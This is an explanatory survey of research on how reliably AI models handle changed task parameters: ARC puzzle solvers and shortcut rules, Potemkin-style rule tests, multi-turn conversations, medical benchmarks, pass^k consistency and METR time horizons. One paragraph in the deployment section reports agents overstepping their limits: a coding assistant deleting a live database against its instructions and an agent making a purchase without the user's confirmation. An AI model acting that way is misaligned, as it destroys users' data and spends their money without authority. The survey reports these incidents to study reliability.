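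The sets also differ in their mix of rules. In 86.8% of the extrapolation puzzles, a cell's next colour depends on the sum of the colours around it, compared with about 24% of the training puzzles. The experiment therefore changes the type of rule, the difficulty and the completeness of the examples all at once, so it cannot show which of them caused a drop in performance.

### Small solvers built for ARC

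Some researchers have trained very small networks only on ARC-style puzzles and achieved surprisingly high scores. Cognizant reports that its 75-million-parameter model solved about 76% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1 but only about 17% of those in ARC-AGI-2, and that combining eight such models raised the scores to about 80% and 22%. The company says training and testing one model took just over four hours on a single graphics processor.

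The model had trained on the demonstration pairs of the evaluation tasks, though not on the test answers. This is legitimate if the aim is to learn each puzzle from its examples, but it means the puzzles were not new to the model at test time. Cognizant also recoloured, rotated, reflected and enlarged the training grids, so a puzzle with changed colours would still fall within the range of the training data.

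Tests of another solver, the Tiny Recursive Model, show how closely such a score can depend on this preparation. The model's main network has 7 million parameters and revises its answer repeatedly. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) tested a published version on the 400 public evaluation tasks. It solved 40% of them, but none when the researchers replaced each puzzle's identification number with a blank or random one.

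According to *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026), solvers of this kind do not see the demonstrations during the test. The model learns from them in training and stores what it needs under the puzzle's number. Without the right number, it has the test grid but no information from the examples, which helps explain the drop to zero. The result shows that the model could not solve a new puzzle without further training, but not that it had memorised the answers.

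The 40% score also depended on having the model answer 1,000 recoloured, rotated or shifted versions of each puzzle and taking the most common answer. With only the original version, it scored 29.25%. Voting would have made no difference if the model had treated every version alike, so its answers must have changed with colour, orientation or position, which should not matter. Roye-Azar and colleagues limit their conclusions to this one version of the model.

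Zhao, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning*, found that the stored information in such solvers can be more than 30 times the size of the main network. For ARC-AGI-1, the usual design keeps about 876,000 entries, one for each version of each puzzle, so the entries for a red-and-blue puzzle and its green-and-yellow copy share no information. The researchers built a table whose entries share information about the puzzle, its colours and its orientation, with a small separate part for each version. It needed a fifteenth of the space, and accuracy rose from 78.5% to 80.7% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 28.2% to 37.2% on ARC-AGI-2, which suggests that treating colour and orientation as parameters of one puzzle helped.

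Their other main finding is that practising many instances of known rules can help a model with other rules. They wrote generators for all 1,000 ARC-AGI-2 training tasks and added the generated puzzles to the training data. The score on the public evaluation tasks doubled from 18.6% to 37.2%, although the generators used only the training tasks' rules. Both versions of the model had seen the evaluation tasks' demonstrations, so seeing them cannot explain the difference. With longer training, the full system reached 84% on ARC-AGI-1 and 46.7% on ARC-AGI-2.

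These scores are far above the 3.5% that Qwen3-1.7B reached in the study by Nishat and colleagues, although the specialised networks are much smaller. The approaches differ in many ways, including the voting, but one important difference is that the specialised networks were trained on each evaluation puzzle's demonstrations, while Qwen3-1.7B was given them only in its prompt. The scores alone therefore do not show that the specialised solvers are better at adapting to unfamiliar rules. A user with a new puzzle would first have to train the network on that puzzle's demonstrations.

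### From small models to frontier models

The leading commercial models would probably show losses of a different size. Claude Opus 5 solved 90.4% of the hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks, while the small fine-tuned models solved almost none of the older ARC-AGI tasks. Larger models also did better on the generated puzzles without fine-tuning. In the tests by Lehmann and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 50% and Qwen3-30B averaged 21%, although both tended to score low on the same families of puzzles.

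A frontier model has also probably seen tables and grids of many sizes, so large grids may not be new to it. In that case, the small models' failure on large grids would reveal little about how a frontier model handles them, but the frontier model could still fail in the same way on another feature that its training covered poorly. In the I-RAVEN-X experiment, for example, GPT-4 was less accurate on enlarged matrices, but outsiders cannot tell whether those matrices were unlike its training data or simply harder.

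Experiments with small models show that a model can score well within the range of parameters it was trained on and far worse outside it, and that the direction of a parameter change can matter as much as its size. They do not show whether a particular frontier model behaves this way. Its developer is best placed to find out, because only the developer can check which sizes, colours and rules the training data contained.

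## Experiments that check whether a right answer rests on the intended rule

A right answer does not show which rule a model used. In a hypothetical puzzle whose intended rule is "recolour the tallest bar", a model could instead recolour the column containing the first coloured cell in the text version of the grid. This shortcut would still work with new colours, taller bars and larger grids, so a researcher who changed only those features would wrongly conclude that the model had learned the intended rule.

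Researchers can look for shortcuts more directly by asking a model to state its rule or use it for something else, such as spotting a wrong answer. Changing a task parameter does not test whether the model can reuse the rule in this way, because the model still has to produce the same kind of answer.

### The rules that models state

*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) presents ten ARC-style tasks for each of 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Each task has three test grids, for 480 in all. Tasks on the same concept can look quite different. In one task on sameness, the solver keeps only the objects that share a shape, and in another, only the lines that run in the same direction.

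Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave all 480 grids to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The models had one attempt at each and were asked for both the output grid and the rule in words. The researchers graded the rules by hand as intended, unintended or wrong. An intended rule uses the concept that the task's designers had in mind. An unintended rule fits all the demonstrations but relies on something else, and a wrong rule does not fit them. When four graders independently classified 192 of the rules, any two of them agreed about 85% of the time on average.

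In one task, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Claude stated this rule, while Gemini sorted the objects by size, then by the number that stands for their colour, and removed the first two. Gemini's rule fitted the demonstrations, but the colour numbers are arbitrary, so recolouring the grid could change which objects the rule removes.

The table shows which kinds of rule accompanied right answers. The models received the grids as text, used a medium amount of reasoning, and could run Python code.

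| Solver | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Not graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's right answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with 7% of people's. Leaving out answers whose explanations were missing or too vague to grade raises the human figure to 9%. If all of those answers had rested on unintended or wrong rules, people would have done about as badly as o3, but that seems unlikely given how often the graded explanations stated the intended rule.

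The human data come from the original ConceptARC study, in which people saw coloured pictures instead of numbers. People who had to work from numbers might find the same shortcuts, but nobody has tested this. Beger and colleagues reply that earlier claims about humanlike reasoning in models relied on scores from the number format, so shortcuts in that format undermine those claims even if people would use them too.

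Unintended rules also worked less well on the test grids. Combining the published percentages with each model's accuracy gives the share of right answers for each kind of rule.

| Model | Right answers with an intended rule | Right answers with an unintended rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 96% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77% | 36% |

Every test grid is a new instance of its task, so these figures suggest that unintended rules work less reliably on new instances than intended ones, even when they fit every demonstration. Part of the difference may arise because harder tasks lead to both more shortcuts and more mistakes.

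All of this depends on whether a stated rule reflects how the model solved the task. The researchers found that the rule matched the output grid in 92% to 98% of the text answers they could check. This makes it less likely that the rules were simply made up, but a model could still have written a rule to fit an answer it had reached another way.

A model's rule for the same puzzle also varied between attempts. When each model attempted 48 of the test grids three times, the overall shares of intended and unintended rules stayed about the same, but the model's rule for a given grid received the same grade all three times in only 54% to 56% of cases. A grade therefore describes one attempt, since the same model may use a shortcut on one attempt at a puzzle and the intended rule on another.

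### Text and images

The researchers also showed the models the puzzles as pictures. The next table compares how often each model produced the right grid with how often it stated the intended rule, whether or not its grid was right. The intended-rule figures for text are derived from the published percentages.

| Model | Input | Right grid | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Text | 75.6% | 57.3% |
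| o3 | Images | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Text | 60.4% | 46.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Images | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Text | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Images | 6.9% | 14.4% |

On text, accuracy overstated how often o3 and Gemini had found the intended rule, by 18 and 14 points. Claude, however, stated the intended rule slightly more often than it produced the right grid, partly because it sometimes wrote a correct grid in the wrong format. The study's general conclusion does not mention this exception.

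On images, accuracy understated all three models' reasoning. They often misjudged the size of the grid or put an object slightly out of place, and one such mistake makes the whole answer wrong. Gemini stated the intended rule four times as often as it answered correctly (5.8%), so its accuracy alone would suggest that it could hardly reason about pictures.

People got 73% of the grids right on their first attempt. With text input and no tools, o3 scored 68.3% at low reasoning effort and 77.1% at medium effort, and access to code did not raise these scores. With image input, more reasoning alone did not help, but at medium effort, access to code raised o3's accuracy from 5.6% to 29.2%, probably because it could use image-processing software to read the grid.

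### Symbols in place of digits

Because many shortcuts relied on the colour numbers, Beger and colleagues ran a small test on the original ARC tasks. They replaced each digit with a symbol, such as "?" for 1 and "&" for 2, and changed nothing else. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 both versions of the public evaluation tasks, twice each.

| Benchmark | Digits, two runs | Symbols, two runs |
|---|---|---|
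| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2%, 80.8% | 63.2%, 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5%, 23.5% | 16.8%, 13.5% |

This directly measures a robustness gap on ARC itself. On ARC-AGI-1 the gap was about 14 points in both runs, far more than the difference between two runs of the same version. A change that leaves every rule intact therefore lowered GPT-5.2's score by more than a sixth.

The researchers conclude that training on ARC tasks has made such models too dependent on the usual digits. The experiment does not show whether GPT-5.2 lost shortcuts based on the numbers or had more trouble processing rows of punctuation. Shuffling which digit stands for which colour would help separate these explanations, because the text would look as familiar as before. The researchers call the study preliminary. It tested one set of symbols on one model, which is no longer among the strongest. Lewis and Mitchell found that symbols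 made little difference to older models on digit matrices, so the effect may not extend to other puzzles.

### New instances from RE-ARC and ARC-GEN

People have to grade the rules that models state, which is slow and leaves room for disagreement. PotARCin, a benchmark that Beger and colleagues released in September 2026, uses programs for grading instead. It covers the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1, each with a generator and a verifier. The verifier is a program that works out the correct output for any valid input grid, so it can grade a puzzle that a model has made up.

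Two earlier projects supplied generators for these tasks. Michael Hodel's RE-ARC (2024) was designed to produce diverse instances, while Michael Moffitt's ARC-GEN (2025) was designed to stay close to the original examples. In one ARC task, every grid is 3 by 3 with one grey cell per row, and that cell's position determines the colour of its row. ARC-GEN keeps the 3 by 3 grids. RE-ARC also makes wider grids, divides each row into three regions, and colours the row according to which region contains the cell that differs from the others.

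Both generators agree with the demonstrations, but a solver who has seen only 3 by 3 grids has little reason to think of regions, so the PotARCin researchers preferred the narrower kind. The programs that models wrote for each rule passed on 57% to 79% of tasks with the narrower instances, but on only about 3% with RE-ARC's. Some of the RE-ARC failures may have occurred because the programs were too rigid, and others because nobody could have inferred the rule. A robustness gap measured with RE-ARC would include both kinds of failure.

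The researchers collected existing programs to use as verifiers and checked them against the original examples, about 250 stored ARC-GEN pairs, and 50 new instances per task. They found a valid verifier for 394 tasks and wrote the other six themselves.

### Five uses of one rule

PotARCin tests five uses of each rule. Four adapt the questions that Mancoridis and colleagues used to look for Potemkin understanding, in which a model passes the usual test of a concept without grasping it. Each time, the model sees the task's normal demonstrations in a new conversation.

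- **Definition.** The model writes a Python program that applies the rule to any grid of the task. The researchers run the program on the original examples and about 300 generated ones.
- **Classification.** The model judges whether each of five new pairs of grids follows the rule. It has to get all five right.
- **Constrained generation.** The model invents a new pair that follows the rule, and the verifier checks it.
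- **Editing.** The model receives a faulty pair and repairs it, changing at most 70% of the cells in either grid.
- **Inversion.** The model receives an output grid and finds an input that would lead to it. In "recolour the tallest bar", it could turn the red bar grey again.

The faulty pairs have to look plausible. Some contain wrong answers that people gave to the same puzzle in an earlier study. Others come from a different instance of the task, a similar task, a verifier with a step removed, or a correct pair with one patch recoloured.

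The researchers ran each of five models twice and also asked them for the ordinary output grid. To check performance on unfamiliar puzzles, they wrote 50 new tasks, called P-ARC, which they judge to be between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 in difficulty.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1, output grid | ARC-AGI-1, all five uses | P-ARC, output grid | P-ARC, all five uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 45.0% | 4.0% |
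| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 64.0% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 31.0% | 6.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% | 24.0% | 1.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% | 17.0% | 2.0% |

The ordinary score poorly predicted how the models ranked on all five uses. Gemini and Claude were almost level on output grids, but Gemini was 20 points ahead when all five uses counted. Kimi had the lowest ordinary score but passed all five nearly twice as often as MiniMax.

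The low figures in the third column need a lot of interpretation. They look alarming because models from early 2026 already solve most ARC-AGI-1 tasks.

### How much of the drop is arithmetic

Requiring five passes lowers any score. A model with a 90% chance of passing each test, independently, would pass all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Beger and colleagues allowed for this by multiplying each model's five scores together, which gives the rate expected if the passes were independent.

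For GPT-5.4, the separate scores ranged from 73.6% to 85.1%, and their product is 34.0%. If its successes had overlapped completely, it would have passed all five on 73.6% of tasks, its lowest separate score. It actually passed all five on 46.6%. On ARC-AGI-1, all five models scored 7 to 19 points above the product of their separate scores, as expected when some tasks are easier than others.

GPT-5.4's average over the five uses was 80.7%, only 3.5 points below its score on output grids. Most of its 38-point drop therefore comes from having to pass all five tests at once. Kimi's average of 73.0% was higher than its output score. At least on these familiar tasks, the separate scores don't support the idea that the models could fill in grids but do little else with the rules.

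For a fairer comparison, the researchers compared asking five different questions with asking the same question five times. They used 20 tasks on which GPT-5.4 had already passed all five uses, and repeated each question ten times. Asking about five different uses exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for asking about one use five times. The difference is statistically significant, but almost all of it depends on the constrained generation test, where results were unusually erratic. Without that test, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that asking different questions exposes failures that repeating one question would miss.

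The study's scores were probably lower because most of the models ran with low reasoning effort, to save money. Claude's success on all five uses fell from 37.6% to 21.8% when it had no reasoning budget. The study also left out stronger models that had appeared by September 2026, which probably lowered the scores too.

ARC demonstrations can also fit more than one rule. If the tallest bar is always the leftmost one in the examples, a model that infers "recolour the leftmost bar" will reject a correct pair in which the tallest bar is elsewhere. The verifier would count this as an error, although the model's rule fits all the examples. The researchers therefore describe classification as a test of agreement with the benchmark's rule.

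The results on P-ARC are harder to attribute to familiarity, because the models had not seen those tasks before. But the human check was informal. Usually two or three team members tried each puzzle, and it stayed in the set if at least one found the right output. They did not record how long it took, and they tested only output grids, so nobody knows how many people would pass all five uses. Most people who understand the rule would still fail to write a correct Python program for it.

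Chance also has a larger effect on P-ARC scores. Claude's 8% comes from 100 attempts at 50 tasks, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. In the classification test, a program that rejected every pair would have scored 16%, better than MiniMax's 14% and close to Gemini's 19%. The models had the most trouble with wrong answers that people had made or designed, accepting 47% to 71% of them as correct.

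### Repeating the test with new instances

The researchers also used generators to check whether a model that had passed all five uses would pass them again on other instances. They chose 20 tasks that GPT-5.4 had passed, leaving out those with very simple rules such as a single rotation, and made ten new sets of questions for each task. GPT-5.4 failed at least one set on 15 of the 20 tasks, and on average it passed 70% of the sets.

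All 20 programs that GPT-5.4 had written worked on 1,000 new instances each, and none failed when the researchers tried up to 10,000 more. Within the range that the generators cover, GPT-5.4 had written down the rules correctly, and changing the instances did not break them. It failed when it had to judge, invent, repair or reverse examples itself.

Ordinary variation between runs probably accounts for many of these failures. In the main experiment, GPT-5.4 passed 185 tasks in its first run, but only 146 of those in the second. In the repeated trials described above, which kept the random seed fixed, it failed at least one of the five uses 25.5% of the time, not much less than the 30% with new instances. The two experiments are not fully comparable, because the second reused the original programs, but they suggest that new instances added few failures beyond those that repetition alone would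 have produced.

### Models that contradict their own program

Because the definition test yields a program, Beger and colleagues could compare a model's other answers with its own rule. They did this only where the program solved all the task's original examples. On ARC-AGI-1, the model's other answer matched the program's output 99.1% of the time when that answer was right and 21.1% of the time when it was wrong. They take this as evidence of a failure like Potemkin understanding, in which a model formulates a rule and then doesn't follow it.

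The low figure of 21.1% mostly reflects the quality of the programs, because a wrong answer has to disagree with a fully correct program. A more useful measure is how often a model that had written a correct program went wrong elsewhere. The published counts give these error rates for the five models combined.

| Use of the rule | ARC-AGI-1 | P-ARC |
|---|---|---|
| Judging a single pair | 7% | 19% |
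| Inventing a pair | 16% | 40% |
| Finding an input | 10% | 30% |

On familiar tasks, a model with a correct program usually succeeded at the other uses of the rule too. On the new tasks, it failed to invent a valid example 40% of the time, although this figure is based on only 128 cases. A model's correct statement of a rule is therefore limited evidence that it will use the rule correctly, especially on an unfamiliar puzzle.

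The model had to infer the rule again in every new conversation, and the ConceptARC study found that models often produce a different rule on another attempt. These errors therefore need not mean that a model held two conflicting rules at once. Some may also be slips in writing out a grid. Both kinds of error affect a user similarly, but a developer could fix the first by having the model save its program and refer back to it, and the second by having the model run the program instead of writing out the grid itself.

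### Solving some test grids of a task but not others

A simpler check needs no new kinds of question. A model that has found a task's rule should solve all of that task's test grids. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) applied this check to a 150-million-parameter network from the company Pathway. The network is a specialised puzzle solver, not a language model, and it processes the demonstrations and the test grid without writing out any reasoning. It had two attempts at each of the three test grids in each of ConceptARC's 160 tasks.

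| Test grids solved | Tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 13 |
| One | 15 |
| Two | 37 |
| All three | 95 |

On 52 tasks, the network solved one or two of the grids but not all. It solved 77.9% of the grids overall, but solved every grid in only 59.4% of the tasks. On the ten copying tasks, it solved 19 of 30 grids but completed only two tasks. Engdahl and colleagues conclude that the network does not apply its rules consistently.

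If the network's results on each grid had been independent of one another, it would have partly solved about 83 tasks, so it was more consistent than that. A partly solved task also may not mean that the network used the wrong rule, since one test grid can be larger or more crowded than the others. Random variation is a less likely cause here than with commercial language models, because the network gave identical answers when the researchers repeated identical requests on ARC-AGI-1. But ConceptARC was part of the network's training data, so its score may overstate how consistent it would be on unfamiliar puzzles.

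It is not known how consistently people solve the same tasks, because Moskvichev and colleagues showed each participant only one of a task's three test grids in the original study. A person who solves the first grid might well get the third wrong.

To find out why the network failed, Engdahl and colleagues generated new puzzles and changed the demonstrations while keeping the test grids identical. In one family of puzzles, the rule is to recolour only the cells inside all of several nested frames. When every demonstration had fewer than five frames, the network solved 19 of 24 test grids with five frames. When one demonstration also had five frames, it solved all 24. The network could apply the rule to five frames but had not reliably extended it from the simpler examples.

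In another family, the solver sorts coloured bars by height. When the demonstrations contained only short sequences, the network solved none of 24 grids with eight bars. Adding one eight-bar demonstration raised this to 13. The network still failed on 11 grids after seeing the rule applied at full length, which suggests a separate difficulty in building the longer output.

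## Evidence from systems in use

People who use chatbots at work change the task all the time, though never by recolouring a grid. Suppose an airline's assistant can cancel bookings. One customer writes "cancel my flight" and another writes "I can't travel on Friday any more". A third gives the booking number only when the assistant asks for it. A programmer renames the cancellation tool, or a family wants to cancel nine bookings instead of one. The airline's policy is the same in every case, so the assistant should always follow it, and it should do the same thing if the same request comes in tomorrow.

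Most evidence about how models handle changes in task parameters comes from experiments on realistic tasks, often with a program playing the user. Observations of real deployments are scarcer. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions three incidents involving agents, which are models that act through software tools. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database although its instructions forbade this, OpenAI's Operator bought something without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave illegal business advice. These incidents show that such failures happen outside the laboratory, but not how often, because there is no count of the requests that went well. They also don't show whether different wording would have prevented the failures.

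### Requests spread over several messages

People often leave out details and add them later. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, simulated this by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces. The instructions covered six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and school arithmetic. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to get 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. The split version mentions the melting last. A model that answers before receiving that piece would give three hours, and then have to abandon that answer.

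Another language model simulated the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per message. The researchers ran 15 models through ten conversations for each instruction and setting, more than 200,000 conversations in all. Every model scored lower on every task when the instruction came in pieces, by an average of 39% relative to its score on the complete instruction. GPT-4.1's score on database queries fell from 93.0% to 46.0%. When the researchers put all the pieces into a single message, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so splitting the instruction had lost little information.

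The models mostly kept their ability to solve the tasks. For each instruction, the researchers compared a model's best conversations (the 90th percentile of its scores) with its worst (the 10th percentile). The best results fell by only 16% on average, but the gap between best and worst more than doubled, to about 50 points, so getting a good answer depended much more on luck. With the randomness in word choice turned off, the two models tested still had a gap of around 30 points.

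Laban and Hayashi found that the models tended to answer too early, guess missing details, and then rely on their own wrong answers. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much as the others. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0% with the complete instruction and 59.1% when the instruction was split across several messages. Repeating everything so far in each new message raised the lower score to 65.3%, and restating the whole request in a final message raised it to 76.6%. Starting a new conversation with all the pieces in one message worked better, raising the score to 90.9%.

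Real users seldom reveal facts one at a time, which makes the test seem harder than real use, but GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became unreliable even when an instruction was split into only two pieces. In other ways the simulation was easier than real use, because the simulated user always supplied every necessary fact in the end.

Newer models still have some of this weakness. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) compares conversations in which a user clarifies, rejects or revises a request with matching single messages, and reports that frontier models still perform worse in the conversations. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses dialogues built from real patients' questions, GPT-5's answers averaged 75.2 out of 100 on the opening question and 59.0 on later ones. The later questions may be harder, so this drop is weaker evidence of the effect of conversation than Laban and Hayashi's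 matched comparison.

*MIRAGE* (2026) reports more favourable results for GPT-5. It tests whether models can still use evidence from earlier in a conversation once the conversation has grown long, and again after software has compacted it. GPT-5 succeeded in all three conditions on 76 of 100 questions, which the paper describes as near-complete stability. The open models' performance fell by 43% or more.

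### Medical questions with altered answers

MedQA is a multiple-choice benchmark of medical exam questions, and many models answer nearly all of them correctly. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 100 of these questions with "None of the other answers", leaving the patient and the symptoms unchanged. A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them.

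All six models did worse. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%, and Llama-3.3-70B from 80.9% to 42.6%. The other three, which like Llama were not reasoning models, lost 26 to 37 points. The samples are small, and the 95% interval for DeepSeek-R1's loss is about 3 to 19 points, but chance cannot explain the larger drops.

The researchers interpret the losses as a sign that models match familiar patterns instead of reasoning. This is plausible, but the altered question is also harder, because a student can no longer just recognise the right treatment and must rule out every other option before safely choosing "none of the other answers". No doctors took both versions, so nobody knows how much human scores would also drop. The test is also still a multiple-choice exam, whereas doctors treat patients without a list of options to choose from.

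### A trial with members of the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues came closer to actual use in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), a randomised trial of 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a student with a sudden and very severe headache, and had to name possible conditions and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while the control group used whatever they would normally use at home. Participants consulted the models in their own words, but the illnesses were imaginary, so this was an experiment rather than an observation of patients.

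When the models received the full scenario directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. In conversations with participants, they mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases. Participants using the models included a relevant condition in their final answers less than 34.5% of the time. They did worse at this than the control group, and no better at choosing an action.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and the user supplied more later in only seven of those. The models also reacted to small differences in wording. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

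Much of the loss came from people who ignored or misjudged correct suggestions. This is not a failure of the models' reasoning, but a developer who wants patients to get good advice still has to deal with it. The three models are now old, and the researchers say it is unclear whether better models would narrow the gap with real users.

The trial also gives reason to doubt that simulated users can stand in for real ones. When the researchers replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, the results were better and varied far less, and they predicted the human results weakly or not at all. Laban and Hayashi's simulated users, and those in many tests of agents, may have the same problem.

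### Success on every attempt

A customer-service agent handles the same kind of request thousands of times, so an average success rate can be misleading. *τ-bench* (2024), which tests agents with simulated customers of a shop and an airline, introduced a stricter measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all *k* attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. Programmers more often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds.

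If every attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, then

pass^k = *p*ᵏ and pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If each attempt has a *p* = 90% chance of success, a run of eight attempts succeeds every time in 43% of cases, and a run of twenty in 12%. At least one of eight attempts almost always succeeds.

To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task *n* times, count the successes *c*, and calculate

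C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. If an agent succeeds on three of four attempts, three of the six possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 50%. The estimate is valid only if one attempt does not affect the next, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out. An agent that has already refunded an order cannot try the same refund again from the start, so test software has to reset the records each time.

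*Beyond pass@1* (2026) notes that in the original tests, GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of attempts at the shop tasks, but succeeded on all eight attempts at a task only 25% of the time. If every task had the same 61% chance of success and the attempts were independent, all eight would succeed only 2% of the time. GPT-4o therefore succeeded consistently on some tasks and rarely on others.

Recent models show the same gap between average and consistent success on a larger test. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each model 20 times on each task. A program checks the final records, so a model fails if it updates the wrong customer or makes an extra change. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average, succeeding on 66.5% of attempts, and it succeeded on all 20 attempts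 for 47.5% of tasks. Kimi-K3 averaged 57.4% but succeeded every time on only 17.6% of tasks. For the small open model Qwen3.8-27B, the figures were 51.7% and 10.9%.

*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts τ-bench tasks to Southeast Asian languages, measures consistency by dividing pass^k by the average success rate. With *k* = 20, Li and colleagues' figures give a ratio of 71% for Opus 5, 31% for Kimi-K3 and 21% for Qwen.

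The published standard errors make it possible to compare more models. They show how much success rates differed between tasks, and the more a model's rates sit near 0% or 100%, the less its results vary within a task. If *m* is the average success rate, *V* the variance of the rates between tasks and *N* the number of attempts per task, then two attempts at the same task end differently in a share of cases equal to

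2(*m*(1 − *m*) − *V*) × *N*/(*N* − 1).

| Model | Success on one attempt | Two attempts end differently (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 20% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 26% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 27% |

Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 had the same average success rate, but GPT-5.4's results changed more than twice as often when it repeated a task. Astra was as consistent as Opus 5 but had a lower average, so there were more tasks that it consistently failed. Consistent failures are easier to find in testing, and a company can then avoid giving the agent those tasks.

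Consistency across repeated attempts also depends on the type of task. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave 13 agents three attempts at each of its analytical tasks, which are grouped by the decision they call for. On every "stop" task, GPT-6 Astra either succeeded on all three attempts or failed all three. GLM-5.3-Flash was less consistent on "stop" tasks than on "go" tasks, while Claude Sonnet 5 was more consistent on "stop" tasks. Eleven of the 13 agents did not get all three attempts right on any "divert" task.

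### Consistency and robustness apart from accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University repeated requests to see how steady agents were, and also changed the requests and their surroundings. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and on 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. They left out the other 24 because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

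Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers then reworded each request in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the names and data formats that the tools used. If an agent solves a share *p* of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is

(2*p* − 1)².

Five successes in five attempts score 1, as do five failures. Four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Robustness is accuracy after a change divided by accuracy before it, capped at 1, so an agent that falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. Like the robustness gap, this ratio can hide new failures when new successes offset them.

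Most models coped well when tools failed or were renamed. Rewording caused more trouble, and its effect varied widely between models, although the latest ones generally did somewhat better. Consistency remained low. Over the 24 months, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much faster.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. The measure may also contribute to this result, because a weak model that fails the same tasks every time counts as consistent.

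Li and colleagues attribute 97% of GPT-6 Astra's failures to tool use, but their category includes searches that find nothing and actions that the system rejects because an earlier step is missing. Calling the same tool again may get an agent past a random fault, but not past a missing step. This difference may explain why their finding seems to conflict with the good results with failed tools.

With 26 airline tasks, a score of 80% has a standard error of about 8 points, and running each task five times does not remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. The researchers also used one set of agent software per benchmark and call their way of combining the measures subjective. Their broad finding that accuracy and steadiness can improve at different speeds is better supported than any ranking of models.

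### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

Tasks also commonly become longer. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the research organisation METR measures the length of task an agent can handle, based on the time a human expert needs. METR runs each agent on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve that predicts success from task length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts an 80% chance.

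On 21 February 2026, the estimated time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 on the Time Horizon 1.1 suite was 14 hours 30 minutes at a 50% success rate and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. Requiring the higher success rate shortened the horizon by a factor of about 14. On the same suite, GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes at 50% and 37 seconds at 80%, a factor of about six.

These figures are less precise than they look. On 3 March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that affected its measurements, and since May it has warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) moved to the new suite in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

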